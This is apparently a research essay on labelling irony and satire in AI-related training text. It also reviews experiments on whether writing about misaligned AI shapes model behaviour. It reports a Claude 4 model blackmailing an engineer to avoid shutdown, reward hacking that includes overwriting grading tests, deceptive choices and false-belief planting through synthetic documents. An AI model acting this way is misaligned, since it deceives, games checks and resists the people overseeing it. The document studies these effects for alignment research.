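|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company satire | No | Ironic | Deceives | The company |
| Satire of fear | No | Ironic | Schemes against its owner | People who fear AI |
| Welcoming AI rule | No | Ironic | Takes control | The council, AI enthusiasts or both |
| Parody in an AI's voice | Yes | Told as fiction, ironic | Deceives, overrides its user | Over-friendly assistants and their makers |

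The target needs its own field because the other labels don't reveal it. The Brightloom piece and the piece about Hale both get the frame label "ironic", but the first may well reflect a belief that AIs will deceive people, while the second treats such worries as silly.

Writing can switch quickly between sincerity and irony. Defector's *Google's Got Nothing But Wrong Answers* is a sincere attack on Google's AI search that also mocks the people who promote AI. The writer says that the promoters' predictions depend on which drugs they have taken, and gives the example "Maybe it will try to destroy humanity", followed in brackets by "That feels like uppers." The first sentence could pass for a cautious forecast without the remark in brackets, but a coder should label it as ironic, with AI's promoters as its target.

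### How far readers agree

People often disagree about whether something is ironic. *EPIC*, by Frenda, Pedrani and colleagues, collected 3,000 short exchanges from Twitter and Reddit, each a post and a reply. It asked people from Britain, Ireland, the United States, India and Australia whether each reply was ironic, with about five readers per exchange. In 2,010 of the exchanges, at least one reader disagreed with the others. Of the 2,784 exchanges with enough votes to check for closer splits, 868 had at least two readers on each side.

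Frenda and colleagues kept every reader's label. A majority vote would have reduced the corpus to 649 ironic replies, 2,118 non-ironic replies and 233 ties, without showing how close the votes were. It would also have represented some readers better than others. For example, readers who identified as Asian agreed with the majority less often than readers who identified as White did. A codebook should therefore record who the readers were as well as how many there were.

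Disagreement also varied by topic. On a scale from 0 (everyone agrees) to 1 (an even split), exchanges about science averaged 0.600 and exchanges about the arts 0.459. The corpus isn't specifically about AI, but the science result suggests that a project on AI texts shouldn't expect coders to agree easily.

Irony isn't unusually hard to label compared with similar judgements. *Perspectives in Play* (2025) lists the share of items with some disagreement in four datasets: 66% for irony in *EPIC*, 69% for hate speech, 46% for abusive language and 73% for a writer's stance on an issue. *EPIC* also had more readers per item than the other three (4.72 on average, against roughly three), so there were more chances for someone to disagree, and the raw percentages probably make irony look harder to label than it is.

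Whole articles may be easier to code than short replies because they give the reader more context. *WISE* (2025) describes a dataset of 203 satirical and 283 fake news articles about politics, on which readers reached an agreement score of about 0.69, which *WISE* considers strong. In an exchange reprinted in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (2025), somebody recalls the days when a silver rupee was a day's salary, and the reply is "How old are you?" Most readers took the question as ironic, but it could also be plain curiosity.

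Coders can copy the format of datasets that keep each reader's label. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition on four such datasets, including one with 18,778 exchanges labelled for irony in nine languages. Each record holds the separate answers, the share of readers who chose each answer, and a single overall label. A sarcasm dataset in the competition uses a scale from 1 to 6 instead of yes or no. Its ratings show that even a plain greeting can leave readers in some doubt. In one example, Steve says "hi!" and the response is "hi". Two readers rated this 1, another rated it 2 and another rated it 3.

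The sarcasm dataset also includes ratings from the people who wrote the responses. These ratings are valuable because the share of readers who see irony measures how a text comes across, which may differ from what its author meant.

### How well models recognise irony and satire

Model results from 2025 and 2026 vary widely by task and model. In one task of the competition run by Leonardelli and colleagues, systems had to predict how each individual reader would label an exchange. On irony, the best system was wrong 28.9% of the time, compared with 31.6% for a baseline that always guessed the most common label. No other team did significantly better than the baseline. The teams had more success predicting the share of readers who would see irony, and only two did worse than the equivalent baseline on that task. This is encouraging for coders who want a model to estimate how likely a reader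 is to see irony and don't need to know which readers would disagree.

*Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences* (2026) tested models on single sentences that mix languages. Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, reached 62.4% accuracy with instructions alone and 63.6% when asked to reason step by step. Training it on labelled examples raised its accuracy to 73.9%. The small model Llama 3.1 8B improved more with training, from 40.2% to 67.7%. A developer who plans to use a small model as a coder should expect to label some examples by hand first.

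The gap between small and large models is much wider for satirical news. *Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation* (Gupta, Liu and Joshi, 2026) tested models on 500 articles from The Onion, an American satirical newspaper, and 500 from its Australian counterpart, The Betoota Advocate. The models had to name the real event, person or habit that each article mocked and explain the joke. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored the answers from 1 to 5.

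On the Australian articles, four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored between 1.68 and 2.03 for naming the target when given a plain prompt. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 4.48 on a sample of 100. About half of the small models' answers got the lowest possible score, and the small models often repeated an article's invented people and events as if they were real. A coder that makes this mistake would label satire about a lying AI as a news report.

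The test shows that the larger models can work out what the joke in a satirical article is about. It doesn't show how often they would notice satire unprompted, because the task was to explain articles already known to be satirical. Running a large model over a whole pretraining corpus would be expensive, but a developer could use it only on passages that discuss AI misbehaviour and a cheaper filter on the rest.

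Gupta and colleagues also tried a more structured prompt, in which the model had to identify what kind of unreliable narrator tells the story, what the narrator presents on the surface, what the author means, and how the gap between the two creates the satire. The small models' explanations improved in 16 of 17 comparisons. A version with the same steps but no mention of narrators usually worked even better, so most of the benefit probably came from splitting up the task. A codebook can split it up too, by having coders record the surface account before the author's meaning.

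### What a scraped page loses

In May 2024, Google's AI Overviews, which place a machine-written summary above the search results, presented a satirical article from The Onion as serious advice. When people asked how many rocks they should eat, the summary recommended "at least one small rock per day" and attributed the advice to geologists at the University of California, Berkeley. It also suggested hiding rocks in ice cream or peanut butter (The Journal, 2024).

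Google's summary cited ResFrac, a company that makes software for simulating hydraulic fracturing, rather than The Onion. ResFrac had posted the article on its website in 2021 because the photograph showed a geophysicist who advised the company, according to Defector. The copy lost the cues that give the joke away on The Onion's site, such as the newspaper's name and the other headlines. It also gained a misleading cue, because advice from geologists looks like expertise on an engineering company's site.

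Google's blog post about the errors, *AI Overviews*, confirms that the satire had appeared on a geological software provider's website and adds that few pages discuss the question seriously. It also attributes some other bad answers to sarcastic forum posts, and reports that Google has since limited the use of satire and humour in the summaries. This case is not evidence about training, because AI Overviews look up pages when somebody asks a question. But software that extracts training text from web pages can drop the same cues.

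A developer can keep most of them by storing a few details with each text:

| Cue | What to store |
|---|---|
| Site name | The site's name and address, and the original publisher if the page is a copy |
| Section heading | The section or category, such as "Humour", and any tags |
| Date | The date of first publication, and any later correction |
| Image | The image with its caption and description |
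| Surrounding thread | The post that a reply answers, and the names of the thread and forum |

The thread matters especially on the echo account. Jorgensen, Miller and Sperber (1984), in *Test of the Mention Theory of Irony*, point out that on this account the speaker needs earlier material to echo. Without the friend's promise to be ready by five, "You're so punctual!" might be a compliment. Frenda and colleagues kept the original post with every reply and stored both IDs, along with the forum name for Reddit posts.

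Publication dates can also help, since a date of 1 April would at least prompt a coder to look again. In 2020 the journalist Ben Black published an April Fools' story claiming that the Welsh town of Cwmbran had the most roundabouts per square kilometre in the world. He marked it as a joke the same afternoon, but a larger news site had copied it, and five years later Google's AI presented the claim as real, according to the BBC's *Google AI presented my April Fools' story as real news*.

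Metadata can also mislead when one site republishes another's article. The technology blog Techdirt republished ProPublica's *How Google And AI Nearly Made A Seasoned Reporter Spiral* (2026), a serious news story. The copy's page header lists "Techdirt" as the site name and Techdirt's logo as the image. ProPublica appears only in the description and in a line above the article. A coder who relied on the site name would get the source wrong, as they would with the rock article on ResFrac's site. Searching for phrases such as "originally published by" and for earlier copies of the same text would catch some of these cases.

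If the metadata shows that a text is satire but the model will train only on the text itself, the label should be "ironic in the source, reported as fact in the training text". A forecast separated from its preface should be labelled in a similar way.

### What to do when irony is doubtful

Some cases will stay doubtful even with the full page. Sperber and Wilson argue that there is no sharp boundary between ironic and sincere remarks, because irony is an attitude and attitudes vary by degree. Their example is Mark Antony in Shakespeare's *Julius Caesar*, who repeats that "Brutus is an honourable man" and sounds more ironic each time. A yes-or-no label for such a remark would lose the degree of irony the readers noticed.

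The coder should therefore record the probability of irony and keep the literal reading in a second field. Suppose five people read the remark about the honest machine at the depot, and three of them think it is ironic:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Probability of irony | 0.6 (three of five readers) |
| Literal reading | Reported as fact: the AI tells the truth |
| Ironic reading | The AI deceives |

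If a corpus contained 1,000 remarks with the same split, a majority vote would count 1,000 deceptive AIs and no honest ones, while using the probabilities would give 600 deceptive and 400 honest. The literal field also lets a developer count the corpus with every remark taken literally, which is useful if models turn out to learn mainly from the surface of a text.

A probability estimated from five readers is rough, since one reader changing their mind moves it by 0.2. If the estimate comes from a model, coders should record this, because it may differ from the share of human readers who would see irony.

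The coder should write "unclear" when there is too little context to judge, for example when the post that a reply answers is missing. This label may change if somebody recovers the thread. A probability of 0.5 instead means that readers saw the available context and split evenly, which may be because the text itself is ambiguous.

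## Whether writing about AI risk makes models misaligned

Recording frames this carefully takes a lot of work, and it matters for safety only if texts about misaligned AI change how models behave. Researchers have found that documents about AI can do this, but they disagree about how much of the effect survives post-training. None of the experiments described here tested safety essays separately from other writing about AI.

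### Training models with and without text about AI

A finished model has already learned from the web's essays and stories about AI, so researchers can't easily use one to find out what those texts did. Tice and colleagues trained new models from scratch instead. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the four main versions differed in the text about AI that they learned from:

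- The unfiltered model trained on 500 billion tokens of ordinary web text, followed by midtraining.
- The filtered model trained on the same data without the 9.30% of pretraining data and 7.88% of midtraining data that the blocklist flagged. The researchers made up the difference by repeating other documents.
- Two more models trained on the unfiltered data plus about 1% of machine-written documents. One model got documents in which AIs choose misaligned actions, and the other got documents in which they choose aligned ones.

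The researchers then asked the models 4,174 questions, each of which describes a situation and offers an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, the model is designing its successor and can either make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own values. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from real safety writing, basing 2,671 on articles (blog posts, essays, podcast transcripts and *AI 2027*) and 1,503 on a textbook. The machine-written training documents covered only the situations in the article questions, with about 2,800 misaligned and 2,800 aligned documents for each situation. The textbook questions therefore test whether an effect spreads beyond those situations.

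The table shows the share of misaligned choices. The last two columns are for models that answered without a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the question.

| Model | Articles, before post-training | Textbook, before post-training | Articles, after | Textbook, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 35% | 29% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 31% | 25% |
| Misaligned text added throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
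| Misaligned text added only in midtraining | 67% | 60% | 45% | 38% |
| Misaligned text added only after midtraining | 74% | 68% | 46% | 39% |
| Aligned text added throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% | 10% |

Before post-training, removing the text about AI lowered the rate by 14 points on the article questions and 18 on the textbook questions. Part of this drop may come from the models favouring an option because of its position. Each question appeared with its options in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would score 50%. The unfiltered model had the strongest preference for one position, which would have pulled its score towards 50%. This probably accounts for only a few points, because with most prompts the models picked the first option between 40% and 60% of the time.

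Adding misaligned text throughout training had a much smaller effect than adding aligned text. It raised the rate of misaligned answers by 6 points on the article questions, which the documents closely matched, and not at all on the textbook questions. Each model cost about $35,000 to train, and the researchers trained each version only once. Their error margins of one or two points cover variation in question wording but not variation between training runs, so the 6-point rise is weak evidence.

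Adding the misaligned documents late in training provides stronger evidence. Models that saw them only in midtraining, or only in a short stretch after it, got about a tenth as much of this text but chose misaligned actions far more often. The effect also appeared on the textbook questions. Documents seem to have a larger effect near the end of this kind of training than when spread across all of it.

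### The odd result after post-training

After all the models went through the same post-training, their ranking changed. The model trained on misaligned text throughout made misaligned choices on 27% of the article questions, compared with 35% for the unfiltered model. It also did better than the unfiltered model on the textbook questions and under each system prompt the researchers tried.

Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training can more easily pick out and correct bad behaviour if the model has seen a lot of it early on. If so, removing text about misaligned AI could make a model harder to correct. But they didn't test this explanation, and the model's rate had already begun to fall before post-training. It dropped sharply in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, even though the proportion of misaligned documents stayed the same. The researchers found no obvious mistake in their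 setup that would explain the drop. They trained each version only once, so it could also be chance.

Adding the documents late had the opposite effect. Those models were still at 45% and 46% after post-training, about 10 points above the unfiltered model. So the same documents made the final model either more or less misaligned, depending on when they were added.

The unfiltered model's response to being told "You are an AI assistant" fits the self-fulfilling misalignment hypothesis better. Its rate on the article questions rose from 35% to 41%, while the filtered model's stayed at 31%. We would expect this if the unfiltered model had learned from the web how AIs behave and applied that when told it was an AI. But then the model given extra misaligned text throughout training should have reacted at least as strongly, and its rate stayed at 27%.

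These results also have limits unrelated to frames. The models chose between two written options, which is much simpler than acting over a long task. The researchers' post-training left out reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. Their safety examples were mostly about refusing harmful requests and resisting jailbreaks, whereas the test questions were about deception and seeking power. Post-training that covered those two topics might reduce the differences between the models.

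### What the filter removed and what the added documents contained

Removing nearly all text about AI is a much bigger change than removing safety essays. The filter flagged any document that mentioned "OpenAI" or "LLM", or that contained both a word like "robot" and a word like "deceives" or "dangerous".

Tice and colleagues print passages from three flagged documents, and none of the passages shows a misaligned AI acting. The first is from a university news item about the Pentagon's ethical guidelines for AI. The second is from a podcast transcript. It advertises a free networking course, then a speaker imagines humans sharing the world with an equally intelligent species and predicts "genocidal conflict". The third introduces six types of AI that the writer thinks developers should avoid.

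The 14-point drop is therefore the net effect of removing stories, essays, news and technical writing together. Stories might have added 20 points and essays taken away 6, or each might have added 7. The experiment is consistent with both, so it doesn't show whether safety essays make a model more or less misaligned.

The machine-written documents are closer to depictions. The researchers prompted a model to write about an AI that takes an action, and to explain why the AI took it and why it would not take the alternative. They used the same prompt for every genre, from research papers to science fiction.

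However, the models that wrote the documents often added frames of their own. The printed examples of misaligned documents include a paper about a "hypothetical safety case" and a news article that calls its scenario a thought experiment. A lecture begins "Imagine an AI system", and a textbook chapter describes itself as a cautionary case study whose goal "is not to endorse deception". Under the coding rules for passages, the lecture counts as a supposition and is therefore a framed text. A science fiction passage from the same set, in which an AI called Nysa hides its abilities from its testers, counts as a depiction.

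So the added text mixed depictions with framed texts, in unknown proportions. The appendices give no results by genre or frame. The lectures and papers may have raised the rate of misaligned choices as much as the fiction did, or not at all. The researchers have released the documents, so someone could sort them by frame and train a separate model on each group.

Tice and colleagues also labelled some real safety writing by hand. Their 529 labelled documents came mainly from web pages with science fiction terms, the forum LessWrong and a collection of AI safety literature. They used these documents to check how much the blocklist caught, aiming to flag all 230 they had labelled as misalignment discourse. They did not train a model on this set. The labels wouldn't separate frames anyway, because safety articles and stories about machines fighting humans went into the same category.

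### Stories about well-behaved AIs

Tice and colleagues came closest to testing one genre when they added fiction about good AIs in midtraining. The stories came in two collections. The first had 5,219 texts based on public-domain fiction, rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* in which a steadfast AI keeps the characters company. The second had 28,872 stories about a virtuous character whose name was a special marker found nowhere else in the training data.

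Neither collection worked nearly as well as the documents about AIs making aligned choices. It would be easy to conclude that models learn little from fiction, but the collections differed from those documents in other ways too:

- The documents described the same situations as the test questions, while the stories were mostly about everyday matters.
- The documents were short and almost entirely about the AI's decision. The stories spent most of their words on plot, scenery and other characters, and the AI was often a minor character.
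- In the second collection, the good character wasn't called an AI at all. When the researchers told the model that it was this character, it did better than the unfiltered model. But they had added the stories to filtered data, and filtering lowers the rate by itself.

The stories also showed only good behaviour. Their weak results don't show that stories about murderous computers are harmless.

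Anthropic's researchers had more success with fiction. Kutasov and colleagues investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in a test where the AI learns that a company is about to shut it down and that the engineer responsible is having an affair. They considered whether safety training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, whether the behaviour had spread from other parts of training, or whether gaps in the safety training had left the model to fall back on what it learned in pretraining. They now think the gaps were largely responsible. The safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, while in the test the AI uses tools by itself.

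One of their clues was that, in a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario wasn't named Claude. The researchers suggest that the model then treats the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and writes what it expects an AI in that story to do.

They then trained a model on 14 million tokens of stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail, but the model misbehaved significantly less in the tests. A much larger set of documents about the constitution, combined with stories, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

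Many of these stories describe the AI's reasons and inner life, which may be why they worked better than the rewritten novels. The models and tests also differed, and Kutasov and colleagues say they don't know exactly what such stories need to be effective.

Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) gave the public a simpler version, reporting Anthropic's view that the blackmail was mainly a result of "internet text that portrays AI as evil". Kutasov and colleagues do suspect science fiction, but their experiments added good stories and documents without removing any bad ones. The results therefore show that adding good material helps, but only suggest that science fiction caused the blackmail. They also don't show that safety essays played any part.

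Kutasov and colleagues' method of producing documents is more informative about essays. They found that some of the most effective documents discussed the constitution in an open-ended way, as a student might in a report on a country's constitution. Their instructions asked for a range of tones, with some documents neutral and some critical, but banned any example of a real AI model acting against the constitution, in case Claude learned to behave that way. They don't report what happens without the ban.

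### Documents that make claims about a named model

*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment that used documents discussing reward hacking without demonstrating it. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive phone review from a list of specifications might exaggerate the phone's features.

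The researchers wrote two sets of documents with the help of a Claude model. In one, Claude always reward hacks when it can, and in the other it never does. They trained several of Anthropic's pretrained models on each set and then gave them tasks that tempted them to cheat:

| Model | No added documents | "Claude reward hacks" | "Claude never reward hacks" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model in an internal series | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
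| A Haiku model | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |

Both sets of documents used terms related to reward hacking about equally often, so a keyword filter would have treated them alike. But training on them shifted the models' behaviour in opposite directions, which suggests that the models responded to what the documents claimed and not just to their topic. The result wasn't entirely consistent, since one of the other models in the series did not reward hack more after training on the first set.

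The worst effects were rare. After light post-training that taught only the format of answers, the Haiku model trained on the first set tried to overwrite the tests that graded its code in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for the model without added documents. More realistic post-training removed this difference and the increase in deception, except for a small rise in deceptive reasoning under one method. Slight increases in reward hacking remained, though some may have been due to chance.

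These documents show that a text can affect a model without depicting a misaligned act. But they asserted as fact that a particular model, with the same name as the one in training, behaves in a certain way, rather than presenting a thought experiment or a warning. Hu and colleagues also used far more of this text than a model would normally be trained on for one subject, roughly 150 million tokens in the first set, and placed it all together after pretraining. They say that this made the claims artificially prominent and that the results are not an immediate safety concern for current models.

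### Tests on larger models

Tice and colleagues' models were small by current standards and couldn't carry out long tasks. In March 2026 OpenAI tried the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of its earlier reasoning models. It trained one copy on 230,000 of the misaligned documents (about 340 million tokens) and another on the same number of aligned documents. A third copy skipped this stage. OpenAI then gave all three reasoning training, including reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding, but left out safety training so that it wouldn't hide the documents' effect.

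The three models ranked as expected on Tice and colleagues' own questions. The model trained on aligned documents did best, and the one trained on misaligned documents did worst. The gaps were smaller than in the original experiment, and smaller still on the textbook questions.

The order disappeared in more realistic tests. The models trained on aligned and misaligned documents scored about the same on five of seven chat tests. Of the other two, the model trained on aligned documents behaved better on a test of blackmail, and the model trained on misaligned documents behaved better on a test of concern for people's long-term wellbeing. In tests where the models worked as agents, for example on coding tasks that they could only pass by cheating, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

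With either set of documents, the model also behaved at least as well in the chat tests as the copy that had neither. OpenAI's researchers suggest that any text about alignment may make the subject more prominent to the model, so that it learns good behaviour more easily later. This resembles Tice and colleagues' explanation for their odd result. If it is right, a warning about misaligned AI could do some good even if the AI in it behaves badly. The researchers also raise the less welcome possibility that the documents made the models better at noticing tests.

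OpenAI's negative result has limits. The researchers note that 340 million tokens may be too few and that text the model sees earlier, in pretraining, might have a more lasting effect. They also used the same mixture of papers, lectures and fiction as Tice and colleagues, so their test provides no more evidence about frames than the original did.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) also draws cautious conclusions, based on tests with models of up to 110 billion parameters and up to 1 billion tokens of midtraining. In simple cases, when the post-training examples fitted two possible motives, midtraining could steer a model towards one of them. But models learned rules robustly only if the midtraining or post-training data included demonstrations of them. Discussing a behaviour may therefore teach a model less than demonstrating it, but this finding is about rules that developers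 want a model to follow, and it may not apply to misbehaviour.

Researchers have also asked whether training on documents can prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour begins to behave badly in general. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which documents that broke the link between reward hacking and bad character prevented it. But *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that about 56,000 documents presenting reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour did not prevent it in Llama 3.3 70B. Tice and colleagues' models were all vulnerable to it too, including the one trained on aligned documents. Later training that conflicts with the documents can apparently override what a model learned from them.

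### The case that post-training matters more

The AI Futures Project, which has a stake in the question because it published the scenario *AI 2027*, argues that pretraining has only a minor influence on a model's values compared with post-training. It points out that Claude 4 mostly behaves like the helpful assistant Anthropic trained it to be, rather than like the Terminator. Claude also seems to share Anthropic's interest in animal welfare, which most writers on the internet don't. When models misbehave, for instance by flattering users, the cause is more often something that post-training rewarded.

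The Project also expects this to become more true as developers use a growing share of their computing power for reasoning training. It says it knows of no formal argument linking the share of computing power to the share of influence on a model's values. It interprets Hu and colleagues' experiment as support, because ordinary post-training removed most of the effect even though the documents were unusually prominent.

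OpenAI's results fit this view well. So does a figure from Tice and colleagues, who gave their article questions to OLMo-3 7B, an open model about the same size as theirs. OLMo-3 7B made misaligned choices on 15% of the questions, nearly as low as the 13% for their own post-trained model with aligned text throughout, even though it hadn't trained on their documents. Tice and colleagues had copied most of OLMo-3 7B's post-training but left out the reinforcement learning. The two models also differed in their pretraining data, so the comparison can't show which stage made the difference.

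Claude 4 turned out to be an awkward example, however, because Kutasov and colleagues attribute the Claude 4 models' blackmail to gaps in safety training, where the models fall back on pretraining. One reader of the Project's post similarly objected that a model in a situation unlike anything in its post-training imitates characters from its pretraining data. The reader's example was chatbots that encourage people's delusions, much as flatterers like Iago do in literature. On this view, pretraining matters most in unusual situations, which are also the hardest to cover with tests.

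Hu and colleagues also found that an effect can persist after it seems to have disappeared. They gave models trained on the reward hacking documents post-training that left very little reasoning about rewards, then reinforcement learning that rewarded cheating. All the models cheated more, but those trained on documents saying that Claude reward hacks reasoned about maximising reward much more often than the others.

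Together these results suggest that post-training largely determines how a model behaves in the situations it covers, and that pretraining text can still affect its behaviour in others. They don't show how often those other situations come up when people use the model.

Like Turner, the AI Futures Project argues that one more text about misaligned AI adds very little to the many that already exist. That may reassure a writer, but a developer decides about thousands of such texts at once. If the risk proved serious, the Project would want developers to clean their training data, for example by leaving out misalignment scenarios. Someone would then have to decide which texts count as misalignment scenarios.

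### What a coder can infer about safety essays

None of these experiments compared two models that differed only in whether they were trained on safety essays. A coder therefore has no good reason to mark such essays as harmful or to assume they are harmless. Tice and colleagues' figures are also unsuitable for setting a weight for the essays, because the 14 points cover nearly all text about AI and the added documents mixed several frames.

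Safety essays also differ in ways that the experiments suggest may matter. Some describe hypothetical cases, some state outright what AIs will do, and some describe a named real model's behaviour. Hu and colleagues' documents made claims of the last two kinds. The AI Futures Project mentions an expert who worries more about texts that name a particular model than about texts on AIs in general, because a later model might take the text to be about itself.

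A codebook can record these differences with two extra yes-or-no fields. The third example comes from the list of claims behind Hu and colleagues' documents, and the others are invented:

| Sentence | General claim about how an AI behaves? | Names a real model? | Closest text in an experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Suppose an AI cheated on its safety test." | No | No | The lectures and papers that Tice and colleagues mixed with fiction |
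| "An AI that wants reward will always end up cheating." | Yes | No | Part of Hu and colleagues' documents |
| "Claude, Anthropic's flagship model, will ALWAYS reward hack when given the chance." | Yes | Yes | Hu and colleagues' documents |
| "Check the results by hand, in case the AI has cheated." | No | No | None |

The second and third sentences could easily appear in an essay whose frame label is "argument" or "warning", and that label alone would group them with the fourth. With the extra fields, a developer could find the essays that most resemble the reward hacking documents and test those first.

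## Whether a frame changes what a model learns from a text

The two extra fields record what an essay claims about AIs, but an essay that only says "suppose an AI lied" may make no such claim. The best way to record it depends largely on whether the word "suppose" changes what a model learns. If a model learns the same from "suppose an AI lied" as from "an AI lied", the frame is irrelevant to training, and a developer can give both texts the same label. If the model learns the same thing but less of it, giving the framed text a lower weight makes sense. If different frames teach the model different things, the developer needs a separate label for the frame. The frame matters for describing a corpus in any case, because a combined count of arguments about deception and reports of it doesn't show how common either is.

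### Facts, tendencies and behaviour

A model could learn three things from the news report about the freight depot. It could learn the fact that a scheduling assistant made up the results of a brake inspection. It could learn a tendency, that AI assistants make up results. Or it could learn the behaviour, and make up results itself when somebody puts it in charge of inspections. Researchers can test for the fact by asking about the depot, for the tendency by asking what an AI would probably do in that job, and for the behaviour by giving the model the job.

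The self-fulfilling misalignment hypothesis is about tendencies and behaviour, and Tice and colleagues found that text about AIs can change which actions a model chooses. Many of the experiments on frames test which facts a model learns instead, probably because it is easy to plant a false fact and ask about it later. Models often don't act on the facts they have learned, so those experiments don't settle whether a frame changes how a model behaves.

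Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each false capital. When tested directly, the models preferred the false capital to the true one 95.8% to 100% of the time. The models also played a game in which they answered seven yes-or-no questions about whether a country's capital was among four named cities, and a fixed rule used the answers to pick one of eight city cards. The rule picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did with models trained on true statements. Part of the difference between the two tests arises because the rule can correct one wrong answer. Even so, a model that gives the false answer almost every time it is asked directly may rarely act on it.

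A model's statements about a behaviour can also be a poor predictor of how it will act. The models in *Shallow Beliefs* described reward hacking favourably after training on documents that approved of it, and defended that view in debates. But once they learned to reward hack, they became more misaligned than models that had not been trained on the documents. They scored 0.37 to 0.55 on a combined measure of misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. So a model that can correctly identify a story about a lying AI as hypothetical may still have learned something from the story that affects how it acts.

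### Documents that say they are false

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough work on planting facts. It used synthetic document finetuning, which means further training on machine-written documents that all treat some claim as true. For each false claim, the researchers wrote a detailed description of a world in which it was true. A model then wrote 40,000 documents set in that world, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers, each about 500 tokens long. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained Llama 3.3 70B on the result.

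They planted 24 claims this way, ranging from plausible to absurd. One was that the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV Golf tour in 2022, and another was that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They counted a model as believing a claim if it used the claim in related tasks and maintained it when questioned. For example, a model that believed cakes bake at 450°F should use that temperature when asked to write code for a smart oven. Most of the plausible claims passed these tests, while the absurd ones did less well.

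In an appendix, Slocum and colleagues report adding disclaimers that the documents were false. One disclaimer, a sentence at the top of every document, said that someone had inserted the document into the training data to make models "believe something false". A longer one also listed which parts were untrue. A third called the text "a fake document from Makebelievistan". When the researchers asked the model whether such documents were trustworthy, it easily spotted the disclaimer and recognised that the documents were false. Even so, the disclaimers weakened its belief in the absurd claims but had little or no effect on its belief in the plausible ones.

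An instruction to pretend worked much better. The researchers trained the model on conversations instead of documents, with a system prompt that listed the false claims, labelled them as false, and told the model to pretend otherwise when talking to the user. When the researchers removed this prompt and asked about the claims, the model didn't believe them. The same instruction at the top of documents weakened belief but didn't always prevent it. The conversation format can't explain the whole difference, because a plain disclaimer in conversations again helped only with the absurd claims. Slocum and colleagues think that the instruction let the model treat its answers as role-play, so training changed how it plays a part without changing its ordinary answers.

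Naming real and respected institutions as the source of the documents' claims, inventing believable ones or removing all affiliations made no difference to belief. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief on some tests, but it also changed the documents in other ways.

Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, reports similar results for a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. One set of documents claimed that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. Some copies began and ended with strongly worded statements that none of it had happened. After training, the model called the claim fictional in 22% of its answers, whether or not the documents contained these statements. Across all document sets with such statements, the figure was about 9%. Penman builds on work by Mayne and colleagues, who named the effect Negation Neglect. They found that a model can learn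 the frame along with the content, but that further training eventually undoes this.

Penman then used small added networks to adjust the changes that training made to the model. With these, the model called the planted content fictional about 91% of the time, even though the documents no longer labelled it as fiction. A model can therefore store a claim together with its frame, but ordinary training on labelled text doesn't reliably make it do so.

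Some frames may work better than others. In a few informal experiments, gabeorosan, a user of the forum LessWrong, found that adding the sentence "The document below is false" had little effect on models' belief in a document's claims. Belief fell significantly when the text named a known fiction author as its source or quoted a credible expert calling the claim false. gabeorosan suggests that models respond better to frames that resemble those in their earlier training data. If so, a novel with a famous author's name may be safer to train on than an anonymous story with a disclaimer. But this is one person's short report, and it seems to conflict with Slocum and colleagues' finding that the credibility of the people named in a document made no difference.

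All these experiments measured whether models learned factual claims. They suggest that a developer can't make a document harmless just by adding a line that says it is untrue, especially if its claims are plausible. For a model trained on a lot of text about AI, the claim that an AI lied is probably much more plausible than a claim about a new law of gravity.

### How a model learns what a marker means

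A model might ignore a disclaimer because nothing in its training has shown that disclaimers are worth noticing. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether a model can learn to trust one marker more than another. They used random strings of letters as markers so that the model couldn't already know what they meant. The experiment used Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, and had three steps:

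1. The researchers replaced the names of famous people with made-up aliases and trained the model on questions and answers about them, such as what "xyz" did for a living. They also trained it on definitions, each consisting of a tag, an alias and a name, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". One tag always came with correct definitions, so if "xyz" was Cleopatra, the answers about "xyz" were true of Cleopatra. Another tag always came with wrong ones.
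2. They trained the model on new definitions of new aliases, without any questions or answers. This time the definitions were correct whichever tag they had.
3. They asked the model questions about the new aliases.

The model answered better when the definition had the tag that had been reliable in the first step. The difference was small but consistent over 20 repetitions. Without any explanation of the tags, the model had learned from the first set of documents how useful each tag was, and this changed how much it learned from the second set.

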